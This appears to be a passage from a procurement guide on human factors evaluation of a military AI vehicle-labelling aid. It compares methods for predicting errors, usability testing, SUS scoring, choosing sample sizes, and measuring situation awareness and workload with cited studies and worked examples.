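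### Net-HARMS and EAST broken links

Two other systems methods use networks. Net-HARMS, the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System, starts from a task analysis and links the tasks that affect one another. The team first predicts what could go wrong with each task, much as in SHERPA, and then how each failure would affect the tasks linked to it. For instance, if analysts finish their checks late, the cell may receive twelve reports at once and skim them. In Net-HARMS this is an emergent risk, which the team could easily miss if it considered one task at a time.

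EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork) describes work as networks of tasks, people and information. In the broken-links version, the team removes one connection at a time and asks what happens if that information never arrives. *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems* (Stanton and Harvey, 2016) uses it to model the training of a Royal Navy crew who had to detect a low-flying Hawk jet standing in for a sea-skimming missile. The task analysis showed that the example system already lacks one link, the feedback from the cell to the analysts.

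### Comparing predicted errors with observed ones

SHERPA has been tested more than most human factors methods, with uneven results. In *What price ergonomics?*, published in *Nature* in 1999, Stanton and Young trained eight people in each of a range of common methods and compared their predictions with the performance of 30 people using a car radio-cassette player. SHERPA scored 0.39 for reliability. Its validity, the correlation between predicted and observed errors, was 0.24, where 0 is chance and the highest possible score was 0.92. A model that predicts how long a sequence of keystrokes takes did far better, scoring 0.92 for reliability and 0.77 for validity.

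The same study scored hierarchical task analysis at 0.23 and 0.19. The low reliability conflicts with the close agreement among the surgeons described earlier, so the method's reliability grade should stay at *limited*. Its validity grade should move from *untested* to *limited*, based on one weak result.

SHERPA beats unaided judgement. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber asked two groups of 36 students to predict the errors people would make when buying a chocolate bar from a vending machine. Both groups had a general lecture on human error, and one also had an hour's training in SHERPA. The researchers then watched 75 purchases and saw nine types of error. The SHERPA group predicted more of the nine, but also more errors that the researchers did not see. When 25 students repeated a SHERPA analysis, their results correlated only moderately between attempts.

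The flight deck study by Harris and colleagues is the closest to military work. Eight graduate engineers, all new to the method, predicted the errors pilots would make during an automatic landing in a modern airliner, then repeated the analysis four weeks later. Separately, 46 airline pilots reported which errors they had made or knew that others had made.

The researchers scored each engineer by averaging the share of real errors predicted and the share of non-errors correctly left out. Someone who predicts nothing scores 0.5. The engineers averaged 0.68 on the first attempt and 0.71 on the second, but individuals varied widely. On the first attempt, one predicted 83 of 104 reported errors and another only 38.

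Pooling the predictions appeared to improve the result greatly. Together, the eight engineers predicted 52 of the 57 types of error the pilots reported, with only four false alarms. A buyer should treat that figure as a best case, because the researchers drew up much of the pilots' questionnaire from the same task analysis that the engineers used, which makes matches more likely. Combining everyone's predictions also can't give fewer false alarms than the worst individual had, yet the engineers had between 29 and 86 each on the first attempt. The individual and pooled scores must therefore count errors in different ways, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

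SHERPA's probability ratings can be unreliable even when it predicts the right errors. In the study, 78% of the pilots said they had turned the heading knob when they meant to change speed. The paper's sample SHERPA table predicts this error but rates its probability as medium, which the method defines as having happened once or twice. A new AI aid has no record of past errors on which to base a rating, so a team should not use the probability column to decide which errors to ignore.

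Neville Stanton, a British human factors researcher, co-wrote all three of these studies. In *On the reliability and validity of, and training in, ergonomics methods* (2016), he looked at the books on methods published since the 1999 paper and found that they still reported very little on whether the methods work. SHERPA's grade is *limited, limited, no* because there are so few independent tests.

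### Tests of the systems methods

The systems methods have had fewer and weaker tests. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA, EAST broken links and Net-HARMS on whether the same analysts got the same results twice and whether those results matched a reference analysis. All three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity. STPA produced the longest list of risks, but the differences in performance between the methods were not statistically significant.

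Comparing predictions with a reference analysis is a weaker test of validity than comparing them with errors that people had made, as the SHERPA studies did. A reference analysis is itself a set of predictions, so a match shows only that the analysts agree with the experts who wrote it. If the experts overlooked a hazard, an analyst who finds it gets a lower score.

Dallat, Salmon and Goode, who introduced Net-HARMS, compared its predictions with accident data and found that it had identified almost all the risks that featured in the accidents. This is encouraging, but a method could get the same result by listing nearly every possible risk. The comparison would also have to count false alarms to show that the list was short enough to be useful.

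STPA performed best in a smaller study by McCormack, Read and Hulme, *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. Four analysts assessed the same hypothetical workplace, each using a different method, and STPA had the most hits and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. Because only one analyst used each method, this result may reflect the analyst's skill rather than the method.

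In *Systems Human Factors and Ergonomics Methods*, Jackson, Read and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers have applied these methods. An earlier conference version reported that applications were increasing over time and suggested that complex problems may need more than one method. However, wider use does not make a method more accurate, and combining two lightly tested methods does not make the results better tested.

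No published study appears to have compared predictions from either family with what later happened on a military AI system. STPA and Net-HARMS therefore get the same grade as SHERPA (*limited, limited, no*). EAST broken links gets *limited, limited, close*. The *close* is generous because the Royal Navy work was a case study that didn't test the method's predictions.

### Whether analysts need to agree

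Some specialists see low agreement between analysts as a strength. In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, by Salmon, Read and colleagues, seven researchers give their views on the question. Paul Salmon describes asking front-line staff, managers and regulators to analyse the same system. Each group produces a quite different analysis because it knows a different part of the work. Agreement is therefore low, but the combined result is much fuller, and he considers it more valid. Gemma Read draws on John Annett's distinction between methods that measure something, such as workload, and methods that help people understand a complex system. She doubts that the second kind should have to meet the same standard of reliability as the first.

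A hazard that only one of five analysts finds can be as deadly as one that all five find. If a ministry rewarded agreement between analysts, it could get it by giving them all the same short checklist, but they would then all miss the same hazards.

Stanton disagrees with his co-authors. He asks why engineers should take seriously a profession that does not know whether its methods work. He accepts that high reliability may be undesirable when people use a method creatively, since it could narrow the range of ideas. But he wants much more reliability in large safety-critical projects, where somebody has to combine the results of several analysts.

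The retest results help to decide between them. Salmon's defence works when analysts disagree because they know different things. But Hulme and his colleagues asked the same people to repeat their analyses, and reliability was still only weak to moderate. A person's knowledge of the system changes little between two attempts, so much of that variation is probably noise, and some of the disagreement between analysts must be noise too.

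Pooling results helps in either case, but it has limits. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* found that individuals using Net-HARMS performed poorly against an expert analysis, and that combining their results significantly improved validity. In a study of pilot error, Stanton and his co-authors pooled predictions from several analysts and several methods. The pooled predictions were better than those from three of the four methods alone, but worse than those from the fourth, a checklist designed for aviation. Adding analysts is therefore safer than adding methods, and a method designed for the task may work better than either.

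### Using the results in a purchase

A buyer should therefore ask for several analysts and keep them apart until each has finished. For the example system, a human factors specialist, a serving image analyst and someone from the intelligence cell would cover most of the reporting chain. The contract should require the supplier to hand over the three separate lists as well as the combined one, because the overlap between them shows how far the analysts agreed.

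The overlap between two analysts' hazard lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the size of an animal population, marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. Suppose one analyst finds 20 real hazards, another finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 times 18 divided by 12, or 30. Together the analysts have found 26, so about four are missing. If only six had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 60 and about 28 would be missing.

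The estimate assumes that the analysts work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. But both analysts will find the obvious hazards and may miss the obscure ones, so the true number is usually higher than the estimate. False entries inflate the estimate, so the team should remove them first. Though rough, the estimate gives a buyer a reason to pay for a third analyst when two lists barely overlap.

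The combined list will be long, and some of its predictions will be wrong. The team can fix some entries immediately, such as buttons that are too close together, without checking whether the error would have happened. The rest need testing in trials. A short session with footage of a convoy will show whether analysts click on the wrong lorry. The team can add rainy footage to the main trial to test the possible weakness on wet roads. Testing for double counting of reports requires an exercise with the intelligence cell, which could use printed reports.

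The ministry should be more suspicious of an analysis that lists no errors than of one that lists many. If a supplier reports that its SHERPA analysis found no serious errors on the labelling screen, the ministry knows only that one or more people looked and found none. In the flight deck study, an analyst with the same training as the others missed 66 of 104 errors. The assurance case should therefore never cite such an analysis as evidence that a screen is safe. The analysis can support a narrower claim, for example that three named analysts examined version 1.2 separately and found 31 possible errors and hazards between them, and that the team removed 14 by redesign and tested the other 17.

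An update that only makes the aid faster may leave the SHERPA table unchanged, but an update that lets the aid revise labels as a vehicle moves creates the risk of the mistimed click in the last row. After each update, the team should mark what has changed in the control structure and the task list, then repeat the analysis for those parts. For a small update, this might take an afternoon.

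## Usability inspection and testing

A predicted error is unconfirmed until someone watches people use the screen, and the supplier has a working screen in the demonstration phase. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) explains that a team can't readily assess usability before an interface and a workflow exist, although a paper mock-up allows a rough rehearsal in the assessment phase. Specialists can inspect the screen themselves or watch analysts use it. Inspection is cheaper and should come first, so that analysts don't waste scarce time finding badly named buttons.

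### Heuristic evaluation

In a heuristic evaluation, usability specialists check the screen against a short list of design principles, called heuristics. Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich drew up the best-known list, which has ten, in the 1990s. Its principles include showing users what the system is doing, using words they know, letting them undo mistakes and not making them rely on memory.

Each evaluator works alone and records where each problem occurs, which heuristic it breaks and how severe it is. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) describes the usual severity scale, in which 0 means the evaluator doesn't think it is a problem, 1 is cosmetic, 2 minor, 3 major and 4 a catastrophe that the developer must fix before release. The evaluators then merge their lists. In the example system, an evaluator might notice that the screen looks the same when the labels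 are turned off as when no vehicle is in view. This breaks the heuristic that a system should show what it is doing, and it deserves a 4 because an analyst could mistake an unlabelled road for an empty one.

Inspection can cover parts of a system that a user test would miss. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* gives advanced and rarely used functions as examples. On the aid, these would include the menu for turning labels off in one area.

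A usability inspection needs more than one evaluator. In an early study that Zhong and colleagues summarise, individuals found between 20% and 50% of the problems, and groups of five found 55% to 90%. Expertise also matters. In a follow-up, three to five usability specialists found 74% to 87% of the problems, while five non-experts found about half. These percentages overstate how much evaluators find, because researchers calculate them from a master list that omits any problem everyone missed. The listed problems are also predictions, and some may not cause users any difficulty.

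### Cognitive walkthrough

A cognitive walkthrough follows one task in detail. The team describes the user, writes down the correct sequence of actions and asks four questions at each step:

- Will the user be trying to do this?
- Will they notice that the control is there?
- Will they connect the control with what they want?
- After acting, will they see that it worked?

A human factors specialist, a designer and a serving analyst could complete a cognitive walkthrough of one task in a morning. At each step, they ask whether an analyst would know what to do and be able to tell that it had worked, and they record each "no" with its reason. Suppose the task is to turn labels off around a village, which requires the analyst to open a menu, choose "detections", draw a boundary and confirm. The team would record a "no" at "detections", because analysts call the labels "boxes" and might not recognise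 the option. They would record another after the analyst confirms, because boxes also disappear when vehicles drive out of view, so the analyst couldn't be sure that the command had worked.

The method suits actions that people take rarely and under pressure, when even an experienced analyst is almost a beginner. However, it starts from a user who already has the right goal, so it can't show whether the analyst would form that goal.

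### Observed user tests

For a user test, the team needs people who resemble the real users. A typical procedure for the aid would be:

1. Recruit serving image analysts who have had exactly the training that the contract specifies, including some from the night shift.
2. Write tasks that give a goal but no steps, such as "Report any military vehicles on this road."
3. Run a pilot session and fix whatever goes wrong.
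4. Ask each analyst to work alone and think aloud while a moderator watches without helping. Run any timed tasks in silence, because talking changes people's pace.
5. Record the screen, the voice and every click, and note errors, unfinished tasks and requests for help.
6. After each task, ask what the analyst expected the system to do.
7. Have at least two evaluators list the problems separately, then merge and rank them.

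Logs can also show where people strayed from the correct path. *An extended protocol for usability validation of medical devices* introduces a count of these deviations and repeats the test with the same users to measure learning. Its demonstration, with 25 healthcare professionals, compared a new syringe pump with an existing one. Repetition helps to separate training problems from design problems. If analysts stop making a mistake by their third session, an hour's practice may be enough to fix it, but if they are still making it, the screen probably needs to change.

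Teams usually rank problems by how many people had them, how serious the result could be and whether the person recovered. Combining these into one score can mislead. Suppose six of eight analysts each lost ten seconds looking for the replay button, while one believed the labels were on when they were off. The mistake about the labels should rank higher, even though it affected only one person.

The US Food and Drug Administration also expects manufacturers of medical devices to examine safety-critical uses qualitatively, according to Israelski's *Basing Acceptance Criteria on Inferential Statistics versus Qualitative Analyses*. It does not accept a pass mark such as 90% of minimally trained users programming a pump within five minutes. Manufacturers had tried to game such targets. A defence contract still needs numerical targets to be enforceable, but the supplier should also have to explain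 every dangerous failure in the test, including those within the permitted 10%.

### The System Usability Scale

After users finish the tasks, many teams give them the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke devised at Digital Equipment Corporation in the 1980s. It has ten statements, alternately positive and negative, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The scorer subtracts 1 from the rating of each positive statement and subtracts the rating of each negative statement from 5, then adds the results and multiplies the sum by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100.

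Suppose an analyst answers 4, 2, 4, 1, 4, 2, 5, 2, 4, 2. The positive statements contribute 3, 3, 3, 4 and 3, and the negative ones 3, 4, 3, 3 and 3. The total is 32, which is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score of 80. This score is best compared with other systems' scores, which average about 68, rather than read as a percentage.

In *SUS*, a retrospective on the scale, Brooke explains that he wanted a quick measure of satisfaction for comparing products or versions. He did not design it to diagnose problems, since he had video recordings for that. In his earlier research on industrial plants and medical decisions, he paid little attention to users' opinions, because safety there depended on people reaching the right conclusion efficiently. An analyst checking labels is in much the same position as those plant operators and doctors.

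A good score doesn't imply good performance. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found generally weak associations among effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. The wording can also be a poor fit for safety-critical equipment. According to *Development and Validation of the NASA Modified System Usability Scale (NMSUS)*, astronauts testing spacecraft repeatedly commented that some statements did not suit the systems. One SUS statement is about wanting to use the system frequently, which makes little sense for an emergency control.

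Small samples also make SUS scores uncertain, a problem that *Empirical Decision Rules for Improving the Uncertainty Reporting* (Clark, Dabkowski and colleagues, 2021) addresses. Brooke cites research showing that 8 to 12 users can give reliable results, which may be enough to tell a good system from a terrible one. But if eight analysts gave an average score of 74 with a standard deviation of 18, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 59 to 89, too wide for a supplier to claim that its screen was better than average.

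On the grading scale used for the other methods, SUS rates *good, good, close* for measuring satisfaction, but its validity is *poor* for measuring whether analysts catch wrong labels.

### Different evaluators, different problems

Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen named the "evaluator effect", the finding that people who evaluate the same interface report different problems. According to MeasuringU, they found that agreement between evaluators ranged from 5% to 65% across several methods. The usual measure of agreement divides the number of problems both evaluators found by the number at least one found. If one reports 14 problems and the other 17, with 10 in common, agreement is 10/21, or 48%.

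Usability evaluators report different problems even when they watch the same recordings. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators analysed the same four taped sessions and together found 93 problems. All four reported only 20% of these, and 46% were each reported by only one evaluator. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, repeated the exercise with 19 experienced professionals in two groups, each watching five users. On average, each person reported about a third of the problems their group found, rising to 50% in one group and 40% in the other for problems that anyone had rated critical or serious.

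The professionals also disagreed about severity. Of the problems that more than one of them reported, 24% in one group and 30% in the other were rated critical by one person and minor by another. A supplier with a single evaluator could therefore give low priority to a problem that another evaluator would have considered urgent.

Sauro, Atkins and colleagues, in *Is What You See What You Get?*, help explain why researchers watching the same usability test report different problems. Four researchers watched 16 people book flights on an airline's website and made 119 notes. The team removed duplicates within each researcher's list, matched problems across lists and discarded 23 items that were suggestions or harmless observations. This left 38 problems, 18 of which only one researcher had found. Agreement between pairs of researchers averaged 41%, and would have been about 36% with the discarded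 items included. The researchers had no agreed definition of a problem, and some recorded their own confusion instead of the participants'.

A project can reduce disagreement among evaluators by defining beforehand what counts as a problem. For the aid, a problem might be any moment when an analyst selects the wrong vehicle, misreads whether labels are on, asks for help or runs out of time. Some disagreement will remain, so the project should keep the evaluators' separate lists and ratings, as it does for error prediction. An image analyst and someone from the intelligence cell should help rank the problems, because a usability specialist may not know the consequences of a wrong report.

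On this evidence, heuristic evaluation and observed tests both get *limited, limited, close*, and the cognitive walkthrough gets *limited, limited, no*.

### How many users to test

More evaluators can find more problems in the same recordings, but they can't find a problem that no participant had. The number of participants needed is usually calculated from the chance *p* that one user reveals a given problem. If users are independent, the chance that none of *n* users reveals it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

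In 1993 Nielsen and Thomas Landauer found that *p*, the probability that a single user reveals a given problem, varied widely between studies. Nielsen later used an average of 0.31, at which five users reveal about 84% of problems. The popular rule that five users are enough comes from this figure. He advised running three rounds of five users and improving the design after each, but many people remember only the advice to test five users.

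| Share of users who reveal the problem | Chance that five users reveal it | Users needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 31% | 84% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

A test with five analysts will miss a problem that affects one in ten more often than it finds it. If the force has 200 analysts, about 20 of them would have that problem in service. Rare problems can be as deadly as common ones, and users of a dangerous system can't wait for the next version. (Proving that a failure is rare, as opposed to finding it once, needs a separate calculation at acceptance.)

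The formula also assumes that every problem is equally easy to find, so using an average *p* when problems vary makes it too optimistic. Suppose half the problems have a *p* of 0.57 and half have a *p* of 0.05. The average is still 0.31, but five users find 61% of the problems rather than the 84% the formula predicts. Fifteen users find 77%, compared with a prediction of more than 99%, and nearly all the problems they miss are those with a *p* of 0.05.

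Real results look more like this second case. In 2004 Law and Hvannberg reported 17 inspections that found 88 problems, 41 of them in only one inspection. The simple formula implies that 11 inspections would have found 80% of the problems. A model that lets *p* vary gives an estimate of about 74 problems still undiscovered and 56 inspections needed to find 80%, with an interval of 37 to 165 inspections.

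Schmettow, Vos and Schraagen (2013), in *With how many users should you test a medical infusion pump?*, tested a prototype pump with 34 users. The test revealed fewer of the problems than much of the literature would predict, and their estimates were unstable at small and moderate sample sizes. They therefore advise against fixing the number of users in advance, and recommend that the team keep estimating how many problems remain and continue testing until it reaches a target. A buyer can similarly estimate missing hazards from the overlap between two analysts' lists. Another approach weighs the cost of each extra participant against the harm from errors that the test would otherwise miss. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective* applies this approach to an adrenaline injector and reports an initial optimum of 100 users, based on the first 20 participants.

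Few forces could release 100 image analysts for testing. A realistic plan for the aid might be three rounds of eight analysts, with a redesign after each round and an estimate of the problems that remain. The rounds cannot be pooled into one sample of 24, because each tests a different version of the screen and a redesign can introduce new problems.

### Outputs that vary

Every participant in a test of an infusion pump can be given the same pump, but two analysts doing the same task with an AI system may see different mistakes. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) makes this point about AI agents, where the same task can unfold differently for different users and even across one user's sessions. The vehicle aid is simpler because a fixed version would normally give the same label to the same footage, but live footage and updates still change what analysts see.

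Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, look back on four of their studies of in-car assistants and image-generation tools. In one, SUS scores often reflected delays and invented answers rather than the design of the interface. A supplier that misread such scores might redesign a good menu. The researchers recommend logging every output, marking events such as a delay of more than three seconds, and interviewing people about their ratings. Their advice comes from reflection on a handful of civilian studies, and they did not test whether it improves results, but logging takes little effort and the logs are necessary for an assurance case anyway.

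They also describe a trade-off between control and realism. Scripted outputs make sessions comparable but omit behaviour that only the live system produces. The team could first compare screens for the aid by replaying recorded labels, including planted mistakes, and then run further sessions with the live software.

Planting mistakes also reduces the number of participants a test needs. Suppose the aid leaves an old label on a new vehicle in one session out of five, and half the analysts who see the mistake accept the label. Each session then has a 0.1 chance of revealing the problem, so the team needs 29 analysts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the team scripts the mistake into every session, the chance per session rises to 0.5 and five analysts are enough. The team can plant only the mistakes it has thought of, so it should take them from the SHERPA and STPA results and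 use the live sessions to look for others.

### Confidence scores and pleasant screens

Nielsen's heuristics do not directly cover a system that works as designed and still gives wrong answers. In 2019 Saleema Amershi and her colleagues at Microsoft published 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction, which 49 design professionals tried out on 20 products (*What Users Think of Generative AI*, 2026). The guidelines include making clear how well the system does its job, making wrong outputs easy to correct and telling users when its behaviour changes. An evaluator inspecting the aid should use them alongside Nielsen's ten heuristics.

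Users need to know how much to trust each output. A human factors annex from the European Defence Agency describes a drone operator who must decide whether to let the drone attack a moving armoured vehicle autonomously. Dust may interfere with the AI, but her screen doesn't show how likely the drone is to succeed. The annex recommends giving her an estimate in a form that won't overload her. It also warns that operators may not know which level of autonomy is active. Nobles's *Human Factors Engineering in Explainable AI* describes a related principle from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that a system should signal when it is operating outside the conditions it was designed for.

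A confidence score can mislead analysts if it was set using footage unlike the footage they will review. Suppose the supplier set the aid's scores using footage in which half the vehicles were military. At the aid's usual error rates, about 95% of military labels in that footage were right, so the aid shows an average score of 95 for such labels. In the district, where military vehicles are rare, only 27% are right. Analysts could read the score easily, understand it as the supplier intended and still be badly misled. The team should compare the scores with results from representative footage before testing how to display them.

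An attractive screen can make this worse. In one of Park and colleagues' studies, drivers' satisfaction depended less on the accuracy of the assistant's answers than on feeling understood. Nobles describes "explainability pitfalls", Ehsan and Riedl's term for explanations that unintentionally give users a false idea of what a system can do. Suppose the supplier adds a friendly sentence explaining each label, and the average SUS score rises from 70 to 82, but analysts reject only 70% of wrong military labels instead of 85%. The number of mislabelled civilian vehicles reaching the intelligence cell each shift would double, from about 7 to 15, yet a team that measured only satisfaction would report an improvement. Every comparison of screens should therefore include wrong labels and count how many the analysts accept, even before the team adds a separate measure of trust.

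### AI evaluators and simulated users

Suppliers under time pressure may offer to have an AI model inspect the screen. Published results are mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified 73% and 77% of the problems in two apps, compared with 57% and 63% for five experienced evaluators combined. It spotted inconsistent layouts well but was weaker on problems that spanned several screens. In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025), the later GPT-4o found only 21.2% of the problems that experts had found in a web system, plus 27 new ones. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt (2025) found that GPT-4o detected problems consistently across repeated evaluations 84% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.50 and the severity ratings were less dependable.

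Much stronger models have since replaced these two, so the figures are a poor guide to what an AI evaluator can find now. Using one as an extra inspector carries little risk, because people can check each problem it reports. It should not be the only inspector, for the same reason that a single person should not be.

Using AI to stand in for the analysts is riskier. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, objected less when an interaction went wrong and often gave more favourable ratings. The main job of an analyst using the vehicle aid is to object when something goes wrong. Simulated analysts could help find software faults overnight, but a claim about how many wrong labels analysts reject must be based on tests with human analysts.

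### Which principles the evidence supports

Usability evidence is most relevant to governability. It can show whether analysts are able to find the control that turns labels off, use it in time and see that it worked. This covers only part of the principle, because people testing a screen are already looking for faults and may notice ones they would miss during normal work. The simulated shift with a planted fault is therefore still necessary.

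Usability testing also supports the part of NATO's explainability and traceability principle that concerns users, because it can show whether analysts understand what a label, score or warning means. It gives almost no evidence on traceability, since a system with a clear screen may still keep incomplete logs.

Usability tests provide weak evidence for the other four principles. A test may reveal that analysts don't know who approves a report, which is relevant to responsibility, or that the screen hides information they need for a legally required check. But it cannot establish that the chain of command is sound or that the use is lawful. It adds little evidence on reliability because it does not measure the aid's accuracy across all intended settings. It is also weak evidence on bias, since a test with eight analysts watching footage from one district cannot show whether errors fall more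 heavily on another.

A suitable claim for the assurance case would be: "Eight trained analysts used version 1.3 for two hours each. Two evaluators found 22 problems, the supplier fixed 17, and a second test with eight other analysts confirmed 15 of the fixes." The case should also list the seven remaining problems and name the person who accepted each one.

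## Measuring operators' understanding, workload and reliance

Teams use simulated shifts to measure whether an analyst six hours into a shift still knows what is on the road, has attention to spare and would notice if the aid began to fail. A usability test cannot show this, even if it shows that analysts know how to turn the labels off. Teams run the simulations mostly in the demonstration phase, when they have both trained analysts and working software.

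### The Pentagon's guide

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office wrote a guide to human systems testing in April 2024. CDAO (2024) announced it in May as one of four test frameworks; the other three cover the AI model, its integration with other systems and its use in operations. The guide sets out 13 concepts for a test team to consider. It is a good checklist, though few projects would have the resources to measure all 13. For the vehicle-labelling aid, the priorities are situation awareness, workload, the analysts' understanding of the aid, and how far they trust and rely on it.

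The guide's most useful rule is to combine observed behaviour, surveys and interviews. Suppose an analyst accepts a wrong label after four seconds. The log records the click but not the reason for it. She reports no more trust in the aid than her colleagues do when surveyed, but explains in an interview that the sergeant had just asked why her reports were late. A team would probably redesign the screen if it had only the log, and would find nothing to fix if it had only the survey. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a similar mix for the Australian Army. Participants made choices in a controlled experiment and answered open-ended questions immediately afterwards.

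The Department of Defense has since issued other documents. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in effect since 9 December 2024, assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas where testing is critical to avoid costly rework. Its companion, the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers systems that need few or no operators. A project can still use the 2024 guide as a checklist, but someone should ask CDAO whether it is still current before citing it in a contract.

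### Situation awareness: SAGAT and SPAM

The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the American engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. The team:

1. uses the task analysis to list what the analyst needs to know
2. turns the list into questions that the simulator's records can answer
3. runs a simulated shift, freezes it at moments the analyst can't predict and blanks the screen
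4. asks a few of the questions, then resumes the shift
5. scores the answers against the records.

For the example system, the questions might be how many vehicles are on the village road, which of them could be military and which will reach the checkpoint first. Another might be whether the labels are on in the northern area.

The result is the percentage of correct answers to each question. Teams often misuse these percentages by averaging them into one score. Suppose analysts are right about nearby vehicles 96% of the time and about nearby people 64% of the time. The respectable average of 80% hides that, in about a third of scenes, the analysts didn't know who was standing next to a possible target. This system would fail a sample requirement from the assessment phase, which was that analysts should report both correctly in 90% of scenes.

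The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which the psychologist Francis Durso and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, questions analysts while they work, with the screen still on. The analyst accepts a prompt when ready for a question. The question then appears, and the software times the answer. A slow acceptance suggests that the analyst is busy, and a quick correct answer suggests that they knew the fact or where to find it. Supporters of SPAM argue that knowing where to look is part of awareness. On this view, an analyst who has forgotten the number of lorries but can count them in two seconds is well informed, although they would get the question wrong under SAGAT.

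SPAM suits exercises that can't be frozen, but answering takes attention away from the task. Analysts also put off questions when they are busy, so the answers come mostly from quiet moments. Under either method, questions can also reveal what is being tested. An analyst who has just answered a question about whether the labels are on will look at them more closely, so a team shouldn't ask about the labels in a shift with a planted fault.

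Endsley (2021) compared SAGAT and SPAM in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. The two methods predicted performance about equally well, but SAGAT detected differences between conditions more consistently, and SPAM was more likely to interfere with the work. Endsley developed SAGAT, so the comparison was not independent. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) examined 14 earlier reviews covering more than 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. It found limited evidence for most of the tools and the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT, but also concerns about how easy SAGAT is to use.

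Good situation awareness doesn't guarantee good task performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between the two. An analyst can know where every lorry is and still accept a wrong label for one of them, so the team also has to count those mistakes.

### Why self-rated awareness is not awareness

Asking analysts how aware they felt, as questionnaires such as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique do, is much cheaper, but analysts cannot take into account what they never noticed. An analyst who missed a family beside a lorry has no reason to lower their rating, whereas one who saw the family and then lost sight of them behind a wall may rate their awareness as poor.

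Self-ratings and SAGAT scores can rank two designs in opposite orders. Suppose that on a screen with few details, analysts rate their awareness at 5.8 out of 7 and answer 61% of SAGAT questions correctly. On a fuller screen, they rate it at 5.1 and answer 78% correctly. The fuller screen has made them more aware, including of what they still don't know, so they rate themselves lower. A team that used only the ratings would choose the worse screen.

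Self-ratings measure analysts' confidence, which is useful to compare with whether their answers are correct. Analysts who are both confident and wrong are unlikely to replay the footage or ask the drone crew for another angle. The team should therefore record a confidence rating with each SAGAT answer and label it as a measure of confidence when reporting it in the assurance case.

### Workload: NASA-TLX

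The NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, is the standard questionnaire for workload. After a task, people rate six factors from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also pick which factor in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a factor becomes its weight. Many teams skip this step and average the six ratings, a version known as raw TLX.

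The two versions can give the same person quite different scores. The ratings and weights below come from an invented analyst who has just dealt with a convoy.

| Factor | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 65 | 2 | 130 |
| Frustration | 35 | 1 | 35 |
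| Total | 300 | 15 | 965 |

The six ratings add up to 300, so the raw TLX score is 300 divided by 6, or 50. The weighted ratings add up to 965, so the weighted score is 965 divided by 15, or about 64. A supplier who measured the old screen with weights and the new one without could therefore report a large improvement even if workload had not changed. People who are pleased with their work also sometimes mark the wrong end of the performance scale, which runs from perfect at 0 to failure at 100.

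Researchers have used NASA-TLX for decades in aviation, medicine and military work, and it is a dependable measure of how demanding people found a task. It has no natural pass mark, so a score of 55 means little on its own. A team should compare scores for two screens, or for work with and without the aid, using the same analysts and footage. It should also collect ratings immediately after the event of interest, because an analyst who rates a whole shift will combine four minutes of watching a convoy with seven quiet hours.

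The most serious misuse of a workload score is to treat a low one as a success. An analyst who accepts every label without looking will report very little workload. If the score falls from 64 to 41 when the aid is introduced, the aid may have taken over some tedious searching, or the analysts may have stopped checking its labels. To tell which, the team needs to know how many wrong labels the analysts accepted.

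### Mental models: predicting what the aid will do

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves and when it fails. In a prediction test, the team shows analysts new clips without labels, asks them whether the aid will label each vehicle correctly, and compares their predictions with the aid's output. Asking analysts to describe their mental models mainly tests whether they remember the training course.

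The team should report the share of errors an analyst foresees and the share of false alarms separately, because a single accuracy score may not show whether she understands the aid. Suppose the aid is wrong on 30 of 200 clips. An analyst who predicts that it will always be right scores 85% without showing any understanding of when it fails. Another analyst foresees 21 of the 30 errors (70%), but also predicts an error on 34 of the 170 clips that the aid gets right (20%). She scores only 78.5%, although she better understands when the aid is likely to fail.

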